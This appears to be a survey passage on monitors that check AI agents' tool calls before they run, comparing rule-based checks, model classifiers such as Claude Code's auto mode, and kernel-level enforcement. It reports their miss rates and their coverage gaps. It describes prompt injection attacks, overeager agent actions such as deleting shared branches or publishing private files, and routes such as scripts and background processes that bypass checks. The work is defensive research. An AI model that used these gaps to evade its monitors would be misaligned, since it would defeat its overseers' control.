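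Over 38 simulated tasks and four models, the check blocked 206 actions that broke such a precondition. For the simplest planner, which writes its whole plan at once, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by about 11 percentage points. The gains for the three more elaborate planners were too small to be statistically significant. In a separate test on 305 tasks in another simulator, the check did not change the correctness of the results. A robot can also satisfy every precondition of this kind and still cause harm, for example by picking up a full mug and emptying it over a laptop, although Bui and colleagues call the check a safety layer.

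*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses actions that a robot can carry out but that are dangerous. One of its rules forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas. A fine-tuned language model translates the rule from a sentence into a fixed format that lists the two substances, the actions covered (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to test, the severity and the response. When the robot is about to pour acid, the monitor looks up what the receiving container already holds and blocks the action if it holds bleach.

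To apply this rule, the monitor must keep track of what each flask contains, because the pouring motion is the same whatever is inside. The simulator keeps a perfect record of every container, but a real laboratory has unlabelled flasks and faulty sensors, and Yang and colleagues have not tested LabGuard in one. Their headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The higher figure comes from monitors built by an untrained translation model, so the comparison measures the effect of better translation and doesn't show how common unsafe events would be with no monitor.

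### Calls the agent leaves out

A monitor acts only when the agent proposes a call, so calls the agent wrongly omits are hard for it to catch. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) found that such omissions are common. The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them the tools misbehave, for example by returning errors, incomplete data or a planted instruction. Naik and colleagues ran six models in three widely used agent frameworks and compared each run with the correct sequence of calls.

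The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on the Vectara platform, got 74.8% of the scenarios right. Opus scored 82% on tasks that needed one round of calls and 51% on tasks that needed seven. Naik and colleagues sorted the failures into wrong tools, wrong or missing arguments, missing calls, repeated calls and wrong order. Missing calls were the most common failure for every model, at 36% to 57% of the total, and wrong order was the least common, at no more than 4.4%.

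They conclude that current models have largely mastered the order of calls, but their own example of a missing call shows why order rules are still useful. In the example, an agent creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. A rule in the style of Agent-C would block the event until the agent had checked. A monitor can catch a missing call when a later call depends on it, or when the agent tries to finish.

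Naik and colleagues then added three checks that run before each tool call. One checks the call's arguments, another looks for a required call that the agent skipped, and the third looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. With Opus 4.5, these checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and caused failures in two of the 429 that had succeeded. They raised the scores of all six models by 2.8 to 7.7 points, more than safety instructions in the prompt did.

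The paper calls the three checks rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the decision in each, so the result is weak evidence about fixed rules. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and graded the runs, which may favour checks that apply similar standards, yet four out of five failures remained.

### The invoice cases at the last call

The contacts rule written for case D also helps in case B, where a hidden instruction tells the agent to mail bank statements to an outside address. When the agent proposes the email, the monitor has the actual address and attachment, so wording that might have fooled a filter no longer matters. If the thief is in the contacts, perhaps as a small supplier, the office needs a second rule about who may receive bank statements.

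In case C, a monitor that keeps a record of earlier calls can block the public link. It has to detect that the archive contains the payroll file, but a call that packs a whole folder may not list the files. A function that looks inside the archive would provide the missing information, just as a function in Agent-C looks up the owner of an order. The agent will already have uploaded the archive when the monitor blocks the link, but nobody outside the company will be able to open it yet.

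Case A, the forged invoice, usually passes because the agent writes a file and emails a known address, as it does every month. A rule could block any invoice that matches none of the company's purchase orders, if the office keeps such records and connects them to the monitor.

These rules also allow case E, in which the supplier list is for a fraud, because the calls are the same as in an honest run. Soteria's formulas allowed it too. If the user mentions the fraud, the message is part of the history $h$, but none of these rules checks what the message means.

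### Dangers that nobody wrote down

Fixed rules cover only the dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Yang and colleagues tested the LabGuard monitor on 70 unsafe laboratory scenarios they had built, using rules that people had labelled by hand so that translation errors could not affect the result. LabGuard caught all 54 hazards that its types of rule could express and missed the other 16, which needed kinds of check it does not have, such as tracking the heat from a reaction.

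Other results look better partly because the rules closely match the tests. AgentSpec stopped every household hazard with rules its developers had written from descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote the household rules from a sample of the hazards, its rules caught 71% of the rest. AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but only after Yang had patched its rules, so Yang does not present the figure as a test on unseen cases.

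Default-deny rules are the usual response to dangers that a rule's author did not foresee. They block everything the author has not listed as safe. AgentSpec's rule for pouring, for example, lets a robot pour water only into listed objects, such as houseplants. This protects laptops, toasters and any device the author never considered, but it also blocks harmless actions the author forgot to list.

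That burden is hard to estimate from the published tests, because the fall from 58.6% to 54.3% on safe household tasks reflects all of AgentSpec's rules together, and real homes contain more objects than a benchmark. In an office, the contacts rule is a default-deny rule for recipients. If the agent sends 200 emails a month and ten go to new correspondents, the user has to approve only those ten, which is bearable. A similar list of approved attachments could interrupt nearly every task, since most attachments are new.

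Default deny also protects only against what its rules cover. The rules still let the robot water a houseplant that stands on a power strip, and they let the office agent send the payroll file to anyone in the contacts. Someone again has to think of a rule about payroll files to prevent that leak.

The same choice arises when the monitor fails. AgentTrust returns "review" if its own code crashes, so the crash does not silently let a call through. LabGuard rejects any translated rule that it cannot turn into a working check, which leaves the hazard behind that rule unguarded unless a person follows up.

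Lists work best for tools with a few well-defined arguments. If an agent may run Python, that one approved tool lets it do almost anything the machine permits, and restricting it to a list of approved scripts would remove most of its usefulness. AgentSpec's rules for code therefore search the program's text for signs of danger, such as a web address that is not on a trusted list. AgentTrust first undoes nine kinds of disguise, including commands hidden in variables, and then applies 170 rules. Yang reports that it still gets about 7% of disguised commands wrong after patching. A script can also do harm without any disguise, for instance by deleting a folder when only the user's earlier messages show that it is the wrong one.

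## Models that judge each action before it runs

Whether a tool call is safe often depends on what the user asked for. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete a batch of branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the user had named those branches, the same command would have been correct. A fixed rule that looks only at the command must treat both requests the same way, but a language model can compare the command with the user's words.

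OpenAI uses a separate model to review Codex's actions, although the agent has also read the request and could be told to check itself. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. An agent working to finish a task is under pressure to treat a permission check as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The harness can also avoid showing the reviewer text that misled the agent. The two models may still make some of the same mistakes.

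### Guards that generate their own checks

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *GuardAgent*, one of the first systems to review an agent's actions before they run. A developer writes a policy in plain language, such as which hospital staff may see which patient databases. For each request, a language model plans how to check it against the policy and writes a short program to do so. The program's output determines whether the agent may go ahead.

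In one test, a nurse asked a question that required both the medication and diagnosis databases, but the policy barred nurses from the diagnosis database. When prompted to judge the request directly, a language model added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permitted list and allowed the request. GuardAgent's program compared the required databases with the permitted ones and blocked the request.

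Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on 316 hospital requests and 200 web tasks. With GPT-4, it made the right decision on 98.7% of the hospital requests and 90.0% of the web tasks, compared with 97.5% and 82.5% for GPT-4 without the generated program. The hospital agent answered all of the permitted questions correctly without the policy, and a separate guard did not change those answers. When the researchers put the policy in the agent's own prompt instead, it answered only 3.2% of them correctly.

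*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, a newer model, needed only a prompt and one worked example to get 99.0% of the web tasks right. But it got only 92.1% of the hospital requests right, compared with 98.7% for GuardAgent.

AGrail can work without a policy written for the particular agent. It starts from general criteria about keeping information confidential, intact and available. For each action, one copy of a language model proposes checks, and a second copy discards the redundant or mistaken ones and carries out the rest, with tools if necessary. If the agent is about to move a file, for example, AGrail can check whether the move would overwrite a file of the same name at the destination. It stores the refined checks and reuses them for similar actions.

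On Luo and colleagues' benchmark of operating-system tasks, AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped every prompt injection and blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. The same model with a plain prompt let 14% of the injections succeed and blocked half the harmless actions. AGrail did worse on some attacks that hide malicious elements in web pages to extract a user's data, with 28% of attacks succeeding in one variant.

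### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is the best-documented monitor of this kind in everyday use. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August.

Fixed rules immediately approve some actions, such as reading files. Shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools go to a classifier, which at launch was a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action's real effect rather than the wording of the command, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script does.

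The classifier first checks the action against more than twenty block rules. These rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. It then looks for exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

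This process runs in two stages to save time and money. In the first, the classifier answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input in the second stage, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally. It can also reuse most of the computation from the first.

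When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user for input. If there is no user interface, Claude Code ends the process. This limit prevents an agent from retrying until the classifier makes a mistake.

Auto mode also includes a language filter, a probe that scans each tool result for text meant to take over the agent. If the probe flags a result, the filter passes it on with a warning to be wary of the content and keep to the user's request. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but hostile text still reaches the agent.

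Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which makes authorisation harder to judge. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so anything the first one asks for looks like a request from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, in case something that agent read has compromised it, but this second check can only add a warning.

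### What the classifier may read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, including its reasoning, so the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving an action. An agent might write that a target "is definitely agent-owned" when it has only guessed. The robot system discussed earlier withholds its planner's explanations for the same reason.

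Anthropic also removes tool results, where most prompt injections arrive, from the classifier's input. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives that instruction. It only has to detect that the agent is about to send out passwords and that the user did not ask for this.

Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the record became longer and included the agent's justifications. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier blocked actions that users had clearly requested. This supports the main reason for using a language model as a monitor, which is that it can use the user's words to approve a risky action that the user wants.

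Without tool results, the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March. By August, it had started giving the classifier certain facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts describe the environment without exposing the classifier to the agent's arguments.

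In the August version, some decisions no longer depend on what the user wants. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on the 10,000 staff tool calls and 52 overeager actions mentioned earlier, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

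| Version | False blocks, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would flag 850, and the second would clear all but 40 of them. But the second stage also makes errors on dangerous actions. Of the 1,000 synthetic leaks, it wrongly cleared 39 that the first stage had caught.

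The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, chance could have moved the result a long way. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For $\hat p = 9/52$, the interval for the true miss rate runs from 9% to 30%. For the synthetic leaks, it is only 4.4% to 7.3% because there are 1,000 of them, but synthetic leaks may differ from real ones.

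The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the 52 actions are not a random sample. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and choose what the classifier reads. The classifier would probably miss more actions in a fresh set.

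In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

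In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness. They wrote 128 requests for server maintenance and similar work that made the user's goal clear but left the targets, the extent of the changes or the risk unclear. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The miss rate for auto mode as a whole was higher, at 81%, because many actions never reached the classifier.

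These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because every request was deliberately ambiguous. They do show that the 17% depends heavily on how clearly users express themselves. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic's changes, the classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

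A prompt injection test by another company, Trajectory Labs, reveals less about auto mode because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times against each of three Claude models. No attack succeeded with auto mode on, and only about two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded with all permission checks off.

The same test provides better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on, so the reviewer cut the success rate by more than two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

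### People and the classifier on the same commands

A monitor that misses 17% of overeager actions may still be better than the permission requests it replaces. Claude Code used to ask the user before most risky actions, and Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands.

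| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. People stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have added very little protection in this test.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care than usual. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study. This matters for the comparison because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not cover the ambiguous cases where the classifier does worst.

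Even with these reservations, the gap is too large to dismiss. Fatigue explains part of it, since testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even the early rate was low, so reducing the number of requests would not be enough to make people reliable.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen different modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in all sessions.

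Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is compatible with the study if the reviewer knows the system well and examines a few important changes, rather than approving dozens of routine commands a day.

### Why people may review plans better than single calls

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

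A plan is easier to compare with what the user had in mind than a permission request for a single command. The plan describes the whole job, often in ordinary language, before the work begins. The request appears in the middle of the job, and the user may need to remember the previous steps to understand the command's purpose. For a task with 50 commands, approving the plan also takes one decision instead of 50.

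The two rejection rates do not measure how well people detect danger, though. A user may reject a plan because it is incomplete or uses a method they dislike, while a routine command usually gives no reason to object. To compare how well people detect danger in plans and commands, researchers would need to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic did with commands. For now, the results support only the conclusion that people scrutinize plans more than commands and are poor at catching dangerous commands one by one.

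This suggests letting a person review the plan and a model review the calls. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Claude Code mode that blocks edits until the user approves a plan. The model is still necessary because a plan lacks many of the final arguments, and the agent may depart from it.

A model can also select the few actions that a person should review. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex within OpenAI. Under manual approval, Codex would have had to ask the user about 720 of them. The reviewer model approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With only three requests, the user can consider each one properly, but they won't see a dangerous action if the reviewer approves it.

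On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions. It also approved 99.1% of the real requests users had approved, which OpenAI counts as evidence that it rarely gets in the way. If those users resembled Anthropic's testers, some of the actions they approved were probably unsafe, so matching their decisions is weak evidence that the reviewer is accurate. OpenAI's own testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

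### Agents that use a screen

An action monitor gets less information from each action when the agent operates a computer through its screen. A shell command may name the file it will delete, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and its effect depends on what is there.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested reviewers on 324 such actions. Each reviewer received the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the proposed action. It had to classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Human annotators had labelled the actions from the same information. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 79.9% correct, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.1 and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

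The reviewers did much worse when the danger came from the state of the computer. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan altered ordinary tasks so that an obvious shortcut would cause harm. In one, the user wants to clear their YouTube history. Deleting all the browser's history would fulfil this harmless request, but it would also erase history that the agent should keep. On 58 actions from altered tasks, no reviewer got more than 57% right, compared with the 53% it would have scored by calling every action "allowed".

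Claude Sonnet 4.5 then carried out 45 altered tasks, with and without Gemini as a monitor. If the monitor blocked an action, the agent could try twice more before the run ended.

| Outcome | No monitor | Gemini as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Task completed with harm | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Run stopped after repeated blocks | – | 4.4% |

The monitor made one of the 17 harmful runs safe, stopped another and left the other 15 harmful. It also stopped one run that had succeeded without it, so the number of safely completed tasks stayed the same. With only 45 tasks, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

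Google uses a similar reviewer in Chrome, where Gemini can browse and fill in pages for the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. If it rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before it buys something or sends a message.

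Parker gives no error rates for the critic. It should work well against an injection that gives the agent a different goal. The YouTube task would be harder, because deleting the history serves the user's stated goal and the warning sign is on the page, which the critic may not read. OSGuard's reviewers could see the screen and still often failed, so access to the page would not be enough.

### The invoice cases with a model as monitor

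These monitors do best on case B, in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to email bank statements to an outside address. Without reading the invoice, a monitor like auto mode's compares the proposed email with the user's request to send the accountant a summary, and the two clearly conflict. Unlike the contacts rule, it could also flag the email if the thief were in the contacts.

The monitor has a good chance of blocking the action in case C, where the agent puts a folder containing the payroll file on a public link, because the user asked only for a summary. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked a similar action when an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The monitor doesn't need a rule about payroll files, or even the information that the folder contains one. It could fail if the user had said "send the accountant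 a link", because the classifier might treat this as consent to a public link. It can also approve a harmful series of actions if each one looks harmless.

The invented address in case D shows a drawback of removing tool results. The classifier's input includes the agent's lookup of the accountant's address but not what the lookup returned, so the classifier can't distinguish a genuine address from an invented one and has to allow both or block both. The simple rule that searches the contacts does better here. A developer could also have the harness run that search and pass the result to the classifier, much as Anthropic now does with facts about code repositories.

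In case A, the user openly asks for a forged invoice. Unlike most fixed rules, the monitor reads this request, but if it only checks for authorisation, it would allow the forgery because the user authorised it. None of the block rule groups Anthropic describes covers fraud. Chrome's critic has the same limitation, because the forgery serves the user's stated goal. A developer would have to add a rule against helping with fraud, which the classifier could then apply without a list of purchase orders to check the invoice against.

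Such a rule would also help in case E, where the user wants the supplier list to commit fraud, but only if the user mentions the fraud.

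## Which actions reach a check at all

Most of the miss rates so far describe how well a check judges the actions it receives. An agent can also act in ways that never reach the check, and a better judge is no help there. The coverage of a check is the share of actions that pass through it before they take effect. If a share $c$ of the unsafe actions reaches the check, and the check misses a share $m$ of those, then the share of all unsafe actions that go ahead is

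$$(1 - c) + c\,m$$

In Ji and colleagues' test of Claude Code, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it, and auto mode as a whole missed 81%. By this formula, about 64% of the dangerous actions reached the classifier. Even a perfect classifier would have missed the other 36%.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the classic requirement for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Most computers then restricted ordinary programs to certain parts of memory but let the operating system use all of it. A flaw anywhere in the operating system could therefore give a malicious user access to everything, and nobody could rule out flaws in a system of more than 100,000 instructions.

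Anderson's solution was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test. It must also run on every access, including the operating system's own, a condition security researchers call complete mediation.

Designers of agent safety systems often assume complete mediation, meaning that every action goes through a check. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gateway that checks every tool call between a model and its tool server, in a deployment with no other path to the tools. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) report that their checker prevented every unsafe execution in a benchmark, but their formal guarantees assume that every change to the system goes through the checker.

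That assumption is reasonable for an office agent that has only mail, contacts and folder tools. It usually fails for an agent that can run commands, because a single command can change many files and open network connections without another tool call. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and common commands that name the file, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. The sandbox covers such scripts, but the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that the sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files. A user who relies on only one of the two controls therefore leaves at least one way to read the file unblocked.

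### Fifteen routes and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find out which actions a check receives. They listed 15 ways an agent's decision can take effect. For example, the harness can run a function in its own process, start another program, open a network connection, or call a tool server (a separate program that provides tools to agents). It can also pass work to another agent or leave a job with a scheduler.

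They then worked out what would happen on each route under eight placements of a check. An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, where the check can evaluate it, and as bypassed if it takes effect without crossing one. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy stops it, such as a block on outgoing network traffic. The table leaves out routes where the result depends on the deployment.

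| Placement | Routes checked, of 15 | Information for the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | None |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Contents of the request |
| The same, with direct outgoing traffic blocked | 1, and 1 prevented | Contents of the request |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 prevented | Contents of the request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
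| Permission system and gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A check in the kernel misses functions that change only the harness's own memory, though a permission system can check those functions. Whether the kernel check covers scheduled jobs depends on the deployment.

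Five routes bypass every check placed above the kernel: file and network operations that the harness process performs directly, traffic through a local helper program, scheduled jobs, background processes that outlive their tool call, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues surveyed place their checks where coverage is narrow, and gateways are the largest group.

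They conclude that combining placements above the kernel adds information but not coverage. For example, adding a gateway to a permission system lets the developer inspect the contents of each request, but the number of checked routes stays at five. The conclusion is right for the five routes that bypass all of these placements, but a little too strong in general. In their own analysis, a gateway can sometimes check a call to a tool server made from inside another tool, which a permission system alone never does, so combining the two could cover an extra route in some deployments.

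Individual products can also differ from the table. For example, Anthropic's permission rules apply to Claude Code's built-in file tools, although Toyoda and colleagues give those tools as an example of direct operations that permission systems do not check.

### Measured coverage

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each placement, using real products such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway. They replayed the actions from a script, without a language model, so every run was the same. Before each run, guardscope sent an action that the policy had to refuse and waited for the refusal, so that a check still starting up would not be mistaken for one with poor coverage.

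A separate sensor in the kernel recorded which actions ran. If an action appeared in the sensor's record but not in the check's own log, guardscope counted the check as bypassed. If the log showed a refusal, the sensor's record had to show that the action had not run.

The results matched the analysis for the kinds of action tested. With both a permission system and a gateway in place, all seven calls to tool servers reached a check. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without a check.

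For the kernel placement, Toyoda and colleagues used the enforcement tool from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which checked seven of the 15 actions, far fewer than 13 routes out of 15 might suggest. It missed the other eight, including all seven calls to tool servers. A kernel tool receives only the kinds of event it has hooks for, and ActPlane had no hooks for these calls or for one type of network message. ActPlane also failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel.

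The permission system received exactly the seven tool-server calls that ActPlane missed. Combined, the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together.

The 15 actions in this small test used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. Toyoda and colleagues also did not measure whether the checks made correct decisions, so an action counts as checked even if a badly written policy lets it through.

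A developer can also increase coverage by blocking routes around the check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a network setup in which tool processes can connect only to the machine that runs the check. Scanning the agent's source code for calls that skip the check takes less work, but the scan cannot inspect third-party code, so it mainly prevents accidental bypasses. *Kairos* (2026) isolates the whole agent so that all its input and output pass through a monitor on the host machine. Coverage then does not depend on whether the agent acts through a declared tool call.

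### Coverage and context

A kernel check covers more routes than a check in the harness but has less information about each action. If the office agent opens the payroll file with a tool, the harness check receives the tool's name, its arguments and the session. A kernel check receives a process's request to open a file at a certain path. That request looks the same whether the user wanted a payroll report or an invoice summary. Other programs on the machine make similar requests, so the kernel check also has to identify which ones come from the agent.

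Network connections are even less informative. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) point out that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker can look alike in the kernel, because both are encrypted connections to a numerical address.

ActPlane labels data to supply some of the missing context. A process that reads a labelled file takes on the label and passes it to whatever it writes. A rule can then stop any process with that label from connecting to the internet, no matter which tool call or script started the process.

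Someone still has to write the rules. Zheng and colleagues studied the written instructions for agents in 64 software projects and found that 74% of the rules a computer could enforce depended on details of the project or the current task. For example, "Run the tests before committing" does not name the test command. They let the agent write such rules itself, because it has already read the project. The agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken rules loaded before it started.

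The ActPlane evaluation used 190 recorded runs, of which 114 broke a rule. In a third of these violations, the agent performed the forbidden action directly through a tool call. In the rest, a script performed the action or a harmless-looking command hid it. ActPlane detected 77% of all violations, while three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Those systems did about as well as ActPlane on the direct violations but caught almost none of the indirect ones.

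Most of ActPlane's remaining misses came from rules that were too narrow. After a language model revised those rules once using evidence from the misses, detection rose to 95%, but this was measured on the same runs. ActPlane also raised false alarms in 18 of the 76 compliant runs. Nearly all of these false alarms came from rules that were too broad.

### Linking system calls to the task

AgentBouncer combines kernel-level coverage with information from the harness. When a tool call starts, the harness sends a monitor the user's task, the call and the agent's stated reason for it. The monitor then receives each system call the tool makes, which is a request to the kernel to open a file or start a program, for example, and decides whether to allow it before the kernel carries it out. Web requests go through a proxy that decrypts them, so the monitor also receives their address and contents.

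The monitor made about 28,000 of these decisions per coding task on average. It used fixed rules for 97% of them and reused verdicts from earlier in the same task for nearly all the rest, which left about eight for a language model. Monitoring added 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. Without the rules and stored verdicts, judging one task would have taken more than 25 hours.

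Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks on a coding agent, divided equally between four methods. The attacker could put a harmful command in the task description, provide a tool with hidden functions, get the agent to run a planted script, or hide code in the project that runs during ordinary work. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of harmless tool calls that each defence caused to fail when there was no attack.

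| Defence | Injected command | Malicious tool | Planted script | Poisoned project | Harmless calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Drift (compares tool calls with a plan) | 34.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (judges each tool call) | 0% | 12.9% | 15.3% | 17.6% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel (judges system events afterwards) | 16.5% | 50.6% | 25.9% | 42.4% | 2.5% |
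| AgentBouncer (judges system calls beforehand) | 12.9% | 7.1% | 15.3% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Drift stopped many injected commands, which appear in the tool call, but it stopped none of the attacks whose harmful part was inside a tool or a script. Few attacks succeeded against Llama Guard 4, but only because it refused most calls of any kind. AgentSpec's rules stopped every planted script in the same test, but one rule did so by refusing any use of Python.

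A check also has to run before the action does its damage. AgentSentinel receives events from inside a running tool only after they have happened, and it responds by killing the process. In 24 attacks, the full damage had already occurred by then. AgentSentinel also did not receive the web address or contents of network requests, and it classified 32 of 100 network attacks as safe, compared with two for AgentBouncer.

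AgentBouncer let 36 of the 340 attacks succeed. Most of these used steps that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Attacks that put text in the task description succeeded about twice as often as the others (14% compared with 7%), perhaps because the language model reads that text too. A language model also doesn't meet Anderson's third condition, because nobody can analyse one thoroughly enough to show that its decisions are correct.

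### Case C inside a script

A monitor that remembers earlier calls can stop the payroll leak in case C because each step is a separate tool call. If the agent instead writes a short script that archives the folder, uploads the archive and makes the link public, the monitor receives one call that saves the script and one that runs it. The salaries are already public by the time the agent proposes to email the link.

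In guardscope's terms, the permission system has checked the script's launch, but the upload has bypassed the permission system. A model that reads the script, as auto mode's classifier can, might still detect the danger, but the script may pack the whole folder without naming the payroll file. If a colleague wrote the script months ago, its text may not be in the trajectory.

A gateway for tool servers receives nothing, because the script contacts the upload service directly. Blocking direct connections on the network would stop this upload, but also that of a harmless archive that is too big to attach.

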